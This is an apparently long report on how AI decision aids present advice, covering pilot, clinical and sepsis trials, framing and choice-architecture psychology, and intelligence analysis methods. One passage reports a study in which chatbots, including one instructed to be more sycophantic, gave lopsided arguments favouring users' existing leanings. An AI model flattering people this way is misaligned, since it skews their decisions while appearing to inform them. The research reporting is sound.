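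The result for the four pilots in the hints group is more interesting, because nobody had recommended Hanover to them. The software had marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, which seven of the eight pilots without AI chose. Those pilots saw the same runway data and dismissed it as unimportant. Many pilots who saw the red marks also thought the runways were fine, but found the colour hard to ignore. "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good," one said. The red marks reflected a poor judgement by the designers, which seems to have influenced pilots who knew better.

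The group with both kinds of help saw the same recommendation of Hanover as the recommendation group, but only half as many followed it. They had been watching the surrounding airports before anything went wrong, so they already had some view of their own. The two pilots in the recommendation group who thought of the traffic had both started by ignoring the recommendations. With eight pilots in each group, this is only a hint, but whether people think for themselves before they see a recommendation may matter more than whether they see one at all.

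### The same prediction in different words

A designer can also keep the machine's prediction and change only its wording. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) showed 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of eight calls to an invented crisis line. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

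Some participants got advice from a language model that the researchers had deliberately biased, so that it suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Others got advice from an unbiased model or no advice. Participants who got advice saw either an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

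The results are odds ratios, where 1 means that the man's race made no difference. If clinicians would call the police on 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 means they would call the police on about 40% of African-American men in the same situation.

| Clinicians' advice | African-American compared with white | Muslim compared with religion not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 |
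| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 |

Only the two figures for biased instructions differ significantly from 1. The other participants showed the same pattern, with figures of 1.55 and 1.72 for biased instructions and 1.02 and 0.83 for biased flags. Clinical experience did not clearly protect against the biased instructions.

Flags also influenced clinicians less than instructions did when the model was unbiased. An instruction from the unbiased model to call the police multiplied the odds that a clinician would do so by 2.74, while a flag multiplied them by only 1.57. For people who weren't clinicians, flags had no significant effect, whether they came from the biased or the unbiased model. These participants avoided the biased model's mistakes largely by ignoring flags, so correct flags wouldn't have helped them either.

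Clinicians did better, using the unbiased flags and disregarding the biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model flagged so many cases for the police that its flags looked unreasonable. If so, the clinicians might have missed a subtler bias. The experiment measured whether people treated the men equally, not whether they sent the right help.

A flag for violence is still a conclusion, like a diagnosis. It is also nearly a recommendation, because there are only two possible responses and a rule connects violence to one of them. Even so, leaving people to take the small step from flag to response seems to have been enough to make them use their own judgement.

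### Arguing for both diagnoses

"Judicial AI" comes closer to framing mode, because it presents evidence for opposing diagnoses and leaves the doctor to judge between them. *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) tested it with eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists, who looked for fractures in 18 difficult X-rays of the spine. The doctors first recorded a diagnosis on their own. They then saw two heat maps of the same X-ray, one highlighting evidence for a fracture and the other evidence against, and could change their diagnosis.

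Experienced doctors became significantly more accurate on complex cases, while less experienced doctors became slightly more confident but not significantly more accurate. Cabitza and colleagues suspect that two conflicting explanations were too much for the less experienced doctors to process.

Fregosi's *How to Explain in XAI?*, a research plan from the same group, explains that the system builds each argument to persuade, even if it isn't factual. Since only one diagnosis can be right, every doctor saw a case for the wrong one on every X-ray, but the experienced doctors improved anyway.

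But they also got a second look at each X-ray, which might have helped without any AI. No group saw one recommendation on its own, so the experiment can't show whether two arguments are better than one answer. The planned follow-up will compare them, using ten written cases and at least 50 clinicians and medical students. The single recommendation will be right 80% of the time. Fregosi expects the single recommendation to produce more accurate diagnoses than the opposing arguments, but hopes the arguments will leave doctors feeling more responsible for their decisions.

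That comparison won't test what happens when both diagnoses are wrong, because each pair will always include the right one. A doctor who sees arguments for two wrong diagnoses would have to reject both and think of a third, and these experiments don't show how often that happens.

### The sepsis trial

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors can raise it with intravenous fluid, though excess fluid can build up in the lungs, or with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested what intensive care doctors do when AI advice about this choice comes as a single recommendation or as a list of options.

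The AI finds 100 past patients who resemble the current one and groups them by the treatment they received. It recognises 12 treatments, each combining a fluid option (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or a drug that removes fluid) with a vasopressor option (none, one or several). The AI then recommends a treatment for the next four hours, choosing the one with the lowest death rate among the similar patients.

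On the records of 6,928 patients, the AI's choices had better estimated outcomes than those of the doctors who treated them. This advantage disappeared for patients with many abnormal test results and for patients whose plausible treatments differed widely. Sivaraman and colleagues picked six complex cases for the trial because doctors in their earlier research had said they wanted help with such cases.

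The 228 American critical care physicians who took part were experienced, and 92% had worked in intensive care for more than five years. The researchers randomly assigned each of them one kind of advice:

- *Recommended treatment:* the treatment with the lowest predicted death rate.
- *Options to consider:* the two or three treatments with the lowest predicted death rates.
- *Options to avoid:* the one to three treatments with the highest.

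Each doctor chose treatments for four to six cases, including one, selected at random, without any AI. Each case had 14 to 16 treatments to choose from. A panel of five sepsis specialists, who did not see the AI's output, had rated every treatment from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). A decision counted as optimal if the doctor chose a treatment with the highest rating for that case.

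| Help | Optimal decisions | Optimal if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The only significant difference in the main analysis was between the recommended treatment and the options to avoid (p = 0.002). The recommended treatment's advantage over no AI fell just short of significance (p = 0.077), and its advantage over the options to consider was less certain still (p = 0.14). The options to consider made almost no difference compared with no AI. When the researchers counted any "good enough" treatment as a success and adjusted for the quality of the advice, the recommended treatment did significantly better than all three alternatives. This was only one of several analyses, so it shouldn't carry much weight on its own.

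Still, this result counts against the premise. The recommendation was optimal only about a third of the time, but doctors who saw it corrected enough of its errors to do at least as well as doctors who saw a list, and probably better.

### Adapting bad advice

To find out how, Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the doctors' choices by their position on the grid. A choice was "mentioned" if the AI had listed it, and "adjacent" if it matched a mentioned treatment on one axis and was one step away on the other. For example, a doctor might accept the AI's advice about fluid but add a vasopressor.

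Doctors who saw a recommended treatment over-relied on it somewhat. They chose it in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for doctors without AI, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. How often they chose an adjacent treatment did depend on the quality of the advice, falling from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good and rising from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor. When the advice was poor, adjacent treatments were far more likely to be optimal than treatments further away. Sivaraman and colleagues use the term *advice adaptation* for when a doctor changes the advice into a better plan nearby instead of accepting or rejecting it.

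One of the six cases was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection, whose blood pressure was 71 over 53 after a litre of fluid in the emergency department. She needed a higher pressure, but crackling sounds in her lungs were a reason to be careful with more fluid. The doctors could choose to give some fluid and start a vasopressor if she didn't respond. The AI could not suggest this because its 12 treatments didn't include conditional plans. Yet the plan was 24 percentage points more popular with doctors who had seen the AI's recommendation than with doctors who had seen nothing from the AI.

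Lists didn't have this effect. When doctors saw a list of options to consider, they chose a listed treatment in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% without AI, and they chose adjacent treatments somewhat less often. In the three cases where the list was poor, doctors who saw it chose a treatment on it 17.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for doctors without AI.

The doctors' comments suggest why. Seven wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and five of the seven had seen a single recommendation. One said it felt as if someone were watching and judging the decision. Six complained of confusion when the AI suggested very different treatments, and five of the six had seen a list of options to consider. "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence," one wrote. Sivaraman and colleagues think a single recommendation leaves doctors more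 attention for the patient because it is simpler than a list.

Another reason may be that a doctor who dislikes one item on a list can pick another, whereas she would have to come up with her own plan if she disagreed with a single recommendation. Picking another item will feel to her like using her judgement, even if every item is bad.

The AI's warnings about treatments to avoid could do harm but had little chance of helping. Warnings against bad treatments changed nothing, because doctors rarely chose those treatments anyway. When the AI warned against a good treatment, the share of doctors choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. In their comments, 23 doctors said they would rather see what to do than what not to do.

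Advice adaptation needs confirmation in other trials. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, to explain an unexpected result. The rise in adjacent choices under poor advice was not significant by itself (p = 0.09). The contrast between good and poor advice was significant, but much of it comes from the fall in adjacent choices under good advice, when many doctors took the recommended treatment. There were also only six cases. If the best treatment in those cases happened to be next to the AI's bad one, moving one step away from the advice would look wise, but the same habit would lead to another bad plan when the AI was completely wrong.

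The lists were also a limited version of framing mode, because they didn't include evidence for or against each treatment or the test result that would settle the choice. Three doctors who were shown which options to avoid asked for an AI that would only present evidence. That is close to what Miller proposes, but the trial did not include such an AI.

### Why the results differ

In the icing experiment and the crisis calls, people coped better with wrong information than with wrong instructions. In the sepsis trial, they seem to have coped better with a wrong recommendation than with a poor list. One explanation is that people can adapt advice only when there are options close to it. A sepsis recommendation can be partly right because it combines a decision about fluid with one about vasopressors, and a doctor can keep one and change the other. There is no intermediate option between calling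 the police and calling an ambulance, or between choosing Hanover and choosing Berlin.

Pilots in the diversion study followed bad advice in the Hamburg scenario, where they had no reason to hurry, so time pressure doesn't explain their over-reliance there. In the most urgent scenario, a passenger's heart attack over the sea, the software recommended Casablanca, and 31 of the 32 pilots chose it, including seven of the eight without AI. That advice was probably right, so the scenario doesn't show how pilots would respond to bad advice when they had no time. Adapting a plan still takes time. The sepsis doctors spent a median of 106 seconds on each case, with a written summary in front of them, and a pilot with ice on the wings may not have that long.

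After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI displays decided at least 85 seconds faster on average than pilots without AI. They decided no faster with recommendations than with hints. Zhang and colleagues think this is because pilots who had not been following the situation had to check a recommendation before they could use it.

Expertise helps in some ways but not others. Experienced doctors could judge between two opposing arguments about an X-ray, and clinicians made some use of accurate flags that other people ignored. But clinicians followed biased instructions much as everyone else did, and when given poor lists of treatments, intensive care specialists picked ones that almost none of them would have chosen alone. Similarly, Benk and Miller found that skill at word puzzles did not change people's evidence thresholds.

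The quality of the list probably matters most. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) tested lists on which every item was sound. They gave 402 American doctors two written cases. In one, a patient with back pain asks for more of the opioid oxycodone, and an alert suggests an anti-inflammatory drug instead. When the alert listed one such drug, 30.5% of doctors switched, compared with 56.4% when it listed two, three or four. Over both cases, the share choosing an alternative rose from 44% to 62%. No AI wrote these lists, and the drugs were so similar that it hardly mattered which one a doctor picked. These doctors could hardly go wrong by choosing from the list, unlike the sepsis doctors, who did go wrong by choosing from theirs.

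The case for framing mode as a protection against a faulty AI is weaker because the frame comes from the same AI that would give the verdict. In the sepsis trial, the list of options always included the treatment that the AI would have recommended alone, so a doctor who got the list still saw the AI's mistake, beside one or two other treatments. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI decision support, argues that even a system that only describes a situation doesn't give neutral information, and may be biased towards goals that conflict with those of the person deciding. The red marks on the wet runways are a small example, since someone had to decide how wet a runway could be before it was marked.

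Withholding the recommendation removes one way for an error to reach the person, but people still need a way to notice errors in the information that remains. Of the 18 pilots who avoided Hanover, 15 gave the traffic as a reason, which they had to think of themselves because the tablet showed nothing about it.

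## How a list of options can steer a choice

If an assistant tells a man to have surgery, he knows what he is being asked to agree with. But if it gives him a list that leaves out a treatment, or makes one sound worse than it is, he may choose surgery and believe the choice was all his own. This is the main objection to the premise that people correct a faulty frame more easily than a faulty recommendation. The way options are presented can determine a choice even when none is recommended, and people may not look for an error where nobody has made a claim.

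Psychologists have studied this kind of influence since the 1970s. An assistant could exert most of it by accident.

### Leaving things out

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. It used a *fault tree*, a diagram that sorts the things that can go wrong with a system into branches. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start. Students estimated what share of starting failures came from each branch. Some saw the full tree, and others saw it with three of the six named branches removed.

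| Cause | Full tree | Three branches removed |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – |
| Ignition | 14.4% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

If the second group had accounted for the branches missing from its tree, its estimate for "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%, the sum of the last four rows. It rose to 14.0%. A third group, whose tree lacked the battery, the fuel system and the engine, estimated 22.7% when it should have estimated 61.1%.

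Everyone had been warned in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", but the warning didn't help much. Ending an assistant's list with "there may be other options" probably won't help much either.

Slovic and colleagues repeated the test with car mechanics who had about 15 years of experience. Those who saw the pruned tree assigned 21.5% to "all other problems" when they should have assigned 44.1%, and the researchers call them almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because measured against people who saw the full tree, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", while students with the same pruned tree moved 16%. But only 29 mechanics took part, and they still failed to account for more than half of the missing share.

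These readers weren't necessarily careless. Anyone who draws a diagram of car faults would normally include the common ones, so a missing cause is some evidence that the cause is rare. Trusting a list this way is sensible when its author is competent, but it becomes over-reliance when the author tends to leave things out. Most of the severe AI errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions. Omissions may also do more harm when people are choosing than when they are estimating, since nobody can choose "all other treatments".

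### Splitting one item into several

The way a list divides up the possibilities matters too. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in *Support Theory* (1994), which holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of *support*, written s, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is then:

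> P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

The important assumption is that a vague description gets no more support than its named parts do together. Suppose that, for the woman with pain in the lower right side of her abdomen, appendicitis has a support of 6 in her doctor's mind and "something else" has 4. The doctor then puts appendicitis at 60%. Now a list replaces "something else" with a kidney stone, a bowel infection and an ectopic pregnancy, and each gets a support of 3. Appendicitis falls to 6 ÷ 15, or 40%, though the doctor has learned nothing new about the patient. In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) suggest that naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, or makes those possibilities more prominent.

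Splitting a possibility into parts can greatly raise the total probability people give it. In two experiments that the psychologist David Mandel published in 2005, undergraduates estimated the chance of a terrorist attack, either overall or separately for attacks by Al Qaeda and by anyone else. On average, the separate estimates added up to 2.4 times the overall estimate. *Medicine in words and numbers* reports a similar result for diagnoses. Participants read three cases and gave probabilities for two named conditions and "other", or for a longer list that broke "other" into named conditions. The estimates added up to more than 100% with both lists, and the excess was greater with the longer one.

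In a related study that bears on evidence displays, Koehler and colleagues found that evidence fitting every hypothesis made each one seem more likely, though it should not have changed their relative chances. They told 115 people at Stanford that a student was majoring in one of four social sciences and had taken a certain course, then asked for the chance of each major separately. Only seven people gave chances that added up to 100% or less. The totals were higher when the course suited all four majors, like statistics, than when it suited none of them, like physics.

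This seems to happen because people who examine one hypothesis undercount the support for the alternatives. If four conditions have equal support, each deserves 25%. But if a reader judges each one separately and counts only half the support for the other three, each condition gets 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 × 3), or 40%, and the four add up to 160%. It seems users could make this mistake with Miller's proposed tool for skin lesions, which shows the evidence on one condition at a time. Showing all the conditions side by side should reduce it.

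Splitting an outcome into parts can also make it seem less likely. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, discuss 13 experiments by Karmarkar and Kupor that found this. People who read that a flea bite carries a 58% chance of infection thought infection less likely if they also read that one kind of flea accounts for 10%, another for 8%, and so on. These people were given a small number for each part, while people in Mandel's experiments had to supply the numbers themselves. A list of surgical complications might therefore frighten a patient if it only names them, but reassure him if it puts 1% or 2% beside each.

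### Order, defaults, wording and decoys

According to survey research that *GYROval* (2026) reviews, people tend to favour the early items in a list they read and the late items in a list they hear. The same list could therefore steer someone towards its early options when shown on a screen and towards its late options when read aloud.

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein reported in 2003 that 42% of people in an online experiment agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in, and 82% when they had to opt out. With no default, 79% agreed. An assistant that lists three treatments and adds "unless you object, I'll book your next PSA test" has set a default, which is close to recommending that option.

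Wording can matter even when the figures are equivalent. In a 1982 study, Barbara McNeil, Amos Tversky and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiotherapy for lung cancer. Some read how many patients out of 100 were alive after treatment, after one year and after five years, and others read how many had died. Among those who read about survival, 18% chose radiotherapy, which nobody dies of during treatment, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. The denominator also matters. Kimihiko Yamagishi found in 1997 that people rated cancer as riskier when it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, even though the second rate is almost twice the first.

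Questions can steer people just as statements can, which is a problem for an assistant that helps mainly by asking them. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which people estimated how deadly various conditions are. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 people who have a heart attack die of it, and their average answer was 13,011. Another group estimated how many people survive for each one who dies, and their answers work out to 131 deaths per 100,000. The true figure was 16,250. Both groups presumably knew about the same amount about heart attacks, so the difference probably came from how the question was asked.

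Adding an option can also change how people choose among the others. A *decoy* is an option that is plainly worse than one of the others and makes that one look better. Dan Ariely offered students a subscription to *The Economist*, either online for $59 or in print and online for $125, and 32% chose the combined subscription. When he added a print-only subscription, also for $125, nobody chose it, but 84% chose the combined one. Including an outdated operation that causes more nerve damage in a list of prostate treatments might make modern surgery look better in the same way.

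Extra options can also make people put off choosing. In a 1995 study, Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir asked family doctors about a patient with arthritis whom they were about to refer to a surgeon. The doctors were 19 percentage points less likely to also prescribe a drug when two drugs were suitable than when only one was. Altinger and colleagues found the opposite with opioids: doctors switched to an alternative far more often when the alert listed more than one. The effect of a longer list seems hard to predict without testing it.

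Most of these experiments used quick, hypothetical choices. A man who spends three weeks deciding on prostate treatment, and talks to a surgeon and his wife, will probably correct for some of the list's influence. He is less likely to correct for an omission if neither of them mentions what was left out.

### Frames written by AI

An assistant could also pass on its own biases, because language models are sensitive to the order of the lists they read. *GYROval* cites a study by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka in which reordering the options lowered models' performance by 13% to 75%. The paper adds that neither telling a model the order is random nor having it reason step by step removes the bias.

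Newer models can do much better. *Maya a1* (2026) tested every rotation of the options in three simple sorting tasks, so that each option appeared in every position. The language model gemma4-31b changed its answer on only 3 of 246 items. But it was at least 96% accurate on all three tasks, and order can have little effect when one answer is clearly right. It could have more effect on a close choice between treatments. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) reports that a pretrained model favoured some labels and some list positions on two tasks with 20 options each.

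These tests measure how models choose from a list, not how they write one. An assistant in framing mode does both, because it must choose which of many possible considerations to list. The user's own opinion could bias that selection.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured this bias and its effect on people's choices. Their 1,500 participants each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they talked to a chatbot, talked to a version of it instructed to be more sycophantic, or got no help.

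The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, the choices of people with opposite leanings moved closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 researchers who predicted the result had expected the chatbot to drive them further apart. People also became slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot raised enough points that people had neglected to outweigh its flattery. People who used a more sycophantic version ended up about as far apart as people with no chatbot.

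This is the most encouraging recent evidence for framing mode, since it suggests that a lopsided set of considerations can still be better than none. But the conversations could include plain advice, so the effect may not be due to the arguments alone. The slant also favoured whatever each person already believed, so it differed from person to person. The finding therefore doesn't address the danger of a list that favours one treatment for everybody.

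Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health issues, some with an AI summary that stressed benefits and some with one that stressed harms. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw one shifted their attitudes about a quarter of a standard deviation towards the side it stressed. A summary about harms shifted attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle, but position made no significant difference to what people intended to do. The summaries took a stance instead of listing facts neutrally, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the shift came from the selection of facts alone.

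A neutral tone does not stop a list of options from steering a choice, and it may add to the effect. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), messages that expressed neutral confidence seem to have shifted beliefs more than others, perhaps because a balanced tone provokes less resistance. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites research in which users regarded some manipulative chatbot behaviours as ordinary assistance. Both findings fit the worry that people are less wary when nobody seems to be arguing with them.

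### Two honest lists for one decision

The man of 62 with early prostate cancer could receive either of these lists. Every figure in both comes from the ProtecT trial.

> List A
>
> Active monitoring: About 97 men in 100 survive the cancer for 15 years. You can still have treatment if your tests change.
>
> Surgery: About 98 in 100 survive the cancer for 15 years. Around one man in five wears pads for leaking urine. After seven years, 82 in 100 don't have erections firm enough for intercourse.
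>
> Radiotherapy: About 97 in 100 survive the cancer for 15 years. By year 12, 12 in 100 have leaked faeces. After seven years, 73 in 100 don't have erections firm enough for intercourse.

> List B
>
> Surgery removes the tumour and halves the chance that the cancer spreads. About four men in five don't need pads.
>
> Radiotherapy treats the tumour without an operation and cuts the chance of spread by almost half. More than nine men in ten don't need pads.
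>
> With no immediate treatment, the cancer spreads in about 9 men in 100 within 15 years. Six in ten have surgery or radiotherapy in the end anyway.

A reader of list A will probably lean towards monitoring, and a reader of list B towards surgery or radiotherapy. This prediction from the experiments above seems fairly safe, but nobody has tested these lists on patients.

List A omits the spread of the cancer, puts monitoring first and splits the harms of treatment into separate items. It also gives figures for erection problems after surgery and radiotherapy but leaves out the figure for monitoring, which is 70 in 100. Without it, a man might blame radiotherapy for all 73 cases in 100, when the difference from monitoring is only 3. List B omits erection and bowel problems, counts the men without leakage rather than those with it, and describes a fall of about five percentage points as a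 halving. It also calls active monitoring "no immediate treatment".

Every line in both lists is accurate, so a reader could discover the slant only by noticing what was left out, which the students with the fault tree mostly failed to do. A table with the same outcomes for every treatment, counted per 100 men, would remove most of the slant, but someone would still have to choose the rows. If the rows were death, spread, urine, erections and bowels, three of the five would be about side effects, and a man who counted rows would think side effects mattered most. *Fault trees* reports that people in the original car experiment judged a branch more important when it appeared as two separate branches.

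### A recommendation has a frame too

Supporters of framing mode make the good point that a recommendation also comes with a frame. An assistant that recommends surveillance without mentioning spread omits the same information as list A. So the fair comparison is between a frame alone and the same frame with a recommendation.

Few experiments make that comparison. In Kornowicz's study of incomes, people who saw the AI's estimate as well as its evidence did slightly worse than people who saw only the evidence, but the difference could easily be chance. Among the pilots diverting from Hamburg, adding a recommendation to the coloured marks made almost no difference to how many overlooked the traffic at Hanover. Both studies were too small to settle the matter, but neither suggests that adding an estimate or recommendation did much harm when people could already see the evidence or the marks.

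The house price experiment looks better for framing mode, but the group that did best also saw evidence for more price ranges than the recommendation group did. Seeing more ranges may have helped them as much as not getting a recommendation.

A recommendation could even help people notice bad framing. If list A ended with "so choose monitoring", the man would know which option its author favored, and he would have more reason to ask why anyone has surgery. This argument is plausible but largely untested. It does fit the sepsis trial, in which most of the doctors who said the AI had made them think harder had seen a single recommendation.

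### Measuring the pull of a list

Researchers can detect steering even where there is no right answer. They can change something about a list that shouldn't matter and see whether people choose differently.

Suppose researchers randomly assign men to see three treatments in one of the six possible orders, and 40% choose surgery when it comes first but only 28% when it comes last. Then position determined the choice for at least 12 men in 100. The true number could be higher, because any men who would choose surgery only when it comes last offset some of those who would choose it only when it comes first. The same method works for other changes that don't change the content, such as replacing "97 survive" with "3 die" or splitting one side effect into two.

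The effects of adding or removing items need more careful interpretation. If deleting an option that nobody wants changes how people divide among the rest, the option was acting as a decoy. But adding the figure for spread to list A ought to change some men's minds. To tell steering from informing, researchers need a standard for what a full list contains. They could then measure how much people's choices differ between a shorter list and the full one.

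A developer can run the order test on the model itself by rotating the options it receives. *Rigel-Ladon* describes a correction that averages over all the rotations and adjusts for the model's preference for certain labels. It cut the share of changed answers from 33% to between 14% and 18%, but requires one run of the model for each rotation. Shuffling the list for each user takes less computation and cancels the effect of order across many users, but each user still sees only one order and can't tell whether another would have changed their choice.

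## Structured analytic techniques in intelligence work, and what tests of them found

Intelligence agencies have tried for decades to make analysts lay out a question fairly before answering it. Several experiments have tested one of their procedures, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). These experiments bear on the premise that people decide at least as well when they get a frame without a recommendation. The parallel is partial because people in most of the experiments filled in the frame themselves, whereas an AI assistant would give users a completed one.

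### Why agencies adopted the techniques

US agencies failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, and before the 2003 invasion of Iraq they wrongly concluded that the country had weapons of mass destruction. Some of the evidence on Iraq came from an informant code-named Curveball, who made up a story about working on biological weapons. Reviews of these failures led to reforms meant partly to reduce bias in analysts' judgements. In 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which directed agencies to use "alternative analysis", then a common name for structured analytic techniques. Britain made similar reforms.

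The techniques were older than the law. Richards Heuer and Jack Davis had promoted them at the CIA, where analysts could take them or leave them. Heuer worried most about *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that fits a view one already holds. ACH is his method for countering it. Three other common techniques are simpler:

- In a *key assumptions check*, analysts write down the assumptions behind a judgement and ask what would follow if each were false.
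- In *devil's advocacy*, someone argues as strongly as possible against the prevailing view.
- *Indicators* are observable events, chosen in advance, that would show which way a situation is moving.

By custom, intelligence analysts inform policy without recommending it. An analyst may report that an attack on an ally is likely and describe the consequences, but the officials who are accountable for the decision choose whether to send troops or a diplomat. The custom also protects the analysis from bias, since an analyst who has argued for sending troops has a reason to find the attack likely. The distinction between informing and recommending isn't always clear. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes a CIA paper that used scenarios to help discuss steps US officials might consider.

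Analysts give verdicts on matters of fact, but they disagree about whether a paper that sets out several possible futures should say which is most likely. Some think it should not, because readers would then ignore the rest. Others think policymakers need the probabilities. Artner and colleagues take the second view in one case, where CIA analysts apparently agreed that one outcome was clearly the most likely and it would have been a disservice to pretend otherwise.

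Most intelligence questions are also factual. According to a primer from the US Defense Intelligence Agency, questions of preference rarely come up in analysis, except when analysts study what a foreign leader prefers. For the man with prostate cancer, the choice of treatment depends heavily on preferences, so tests of intelligence techniques are more relevant to diagnosing his tumour than to making that choice.

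### How ACH works

ACH has eight steps:

1. List all the hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Work along each row, rating how well that evidence fits each hypothesis, from +2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent).
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings in each column and ignore the positive ones. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely.
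6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. List indicators to watch for in future.

Most of the steps break the problem into parts, and the sixth is a search for cruxes. But the fifth step ranks the hypotheses, which is a verdict, so an assistant in framing mode would have to stop before it.

Suppose an army has massed near a border, and an analyst wants to know whether it is preparing to attack or holding an exercise. This story is invented, but the ratings in the matrix come from an example that the psychologists David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami published in 2018.

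| Evidence | Attack | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Field hospitals have moved forward | +2 | 0 |
| Officers' families have left the border towns | +2 | 0 |
| Troops are carrying live ammunition | +2 | +1 |
| The army has cut the region's phone lines | +2 | 0 |
| The army has sent its reservists home | −2 | −1 |
| **ACH score (negative ratings only)** | **−2** | **−1** |

ACH ranks the exercise hypothesis first. Four pieces of evidence strongly suggest an attack, but ACH gives them no weight, so the ranking depends on the one piece that fits neither hypothesis well. If the analyst added up all the ratings instead, the attack would score 6 and the exercise 0.

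Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, uses every row:

> Odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if attack ÷ chance of the evidence if exercise)

To apply it, the analyst has to replace the ratings with probabilities. Suppose ratings of +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2 mean a 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. If the five items are independent, the chance of seeing them all is 6.6% if an attack is coming (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) and 2.6% if it is an exercise (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The evidence is therefore 2.5 times as likely under the attack hypothesis. If the analyst thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand, the chance of an attack is now 71%.

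Heuer ignored support because evidence for a favourite hypothesis often fits its rivals just as well. But Bayes' rule already accounts for this, since such evidence leaves the odds unchanged. The rule about negative ratings seems to come from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that observations can refute a theory but never prove it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but an army that sends reservists home may still be about to attack. With the other numbers unchanged, sending them home would make the exercise more likely only if fewer than 4 in 100 armies about to attack did so.

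ACH also doesn't account for what the analyst knew before looking at the evidence. If only one build-up in ten ends in an attack, the evidence raises the chance of an attack from 10% to about 22%, so the exercise is still more likely. ACH would give the right ranking, but for the wrong reason.

Small differences in how people use the scale can reverse the result. Suppose every analyst agrees that five items count weakly against hypothesis A and three count more strongly against B. They all rate each of the five weaker items −1, so A scores −5. An analyst who rates each of the three stronger items −2 gives B a score of −6 and concludes that A is more likely. Another, who uses −2 more sparingly and rates them −1, gives B a score of −3 and concludes that B is more likely.

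### The first tests

In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer calls the method a "surprisingly effective, proven process", though there was very little evidence for that at the time. An early test came in 2000 from Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), Folker wanted to settle whether analysis is an art, in which case agencies should use track records to find the analysts with the best intuition, or a science, in which case they should train analysts in methods.

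Folker ran two controlled experiments with analysts at regional military intelligence centres. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. Folker concluded that structured methods had a real advantage, but according to Artner and colleagues, the results were more mixed than that.

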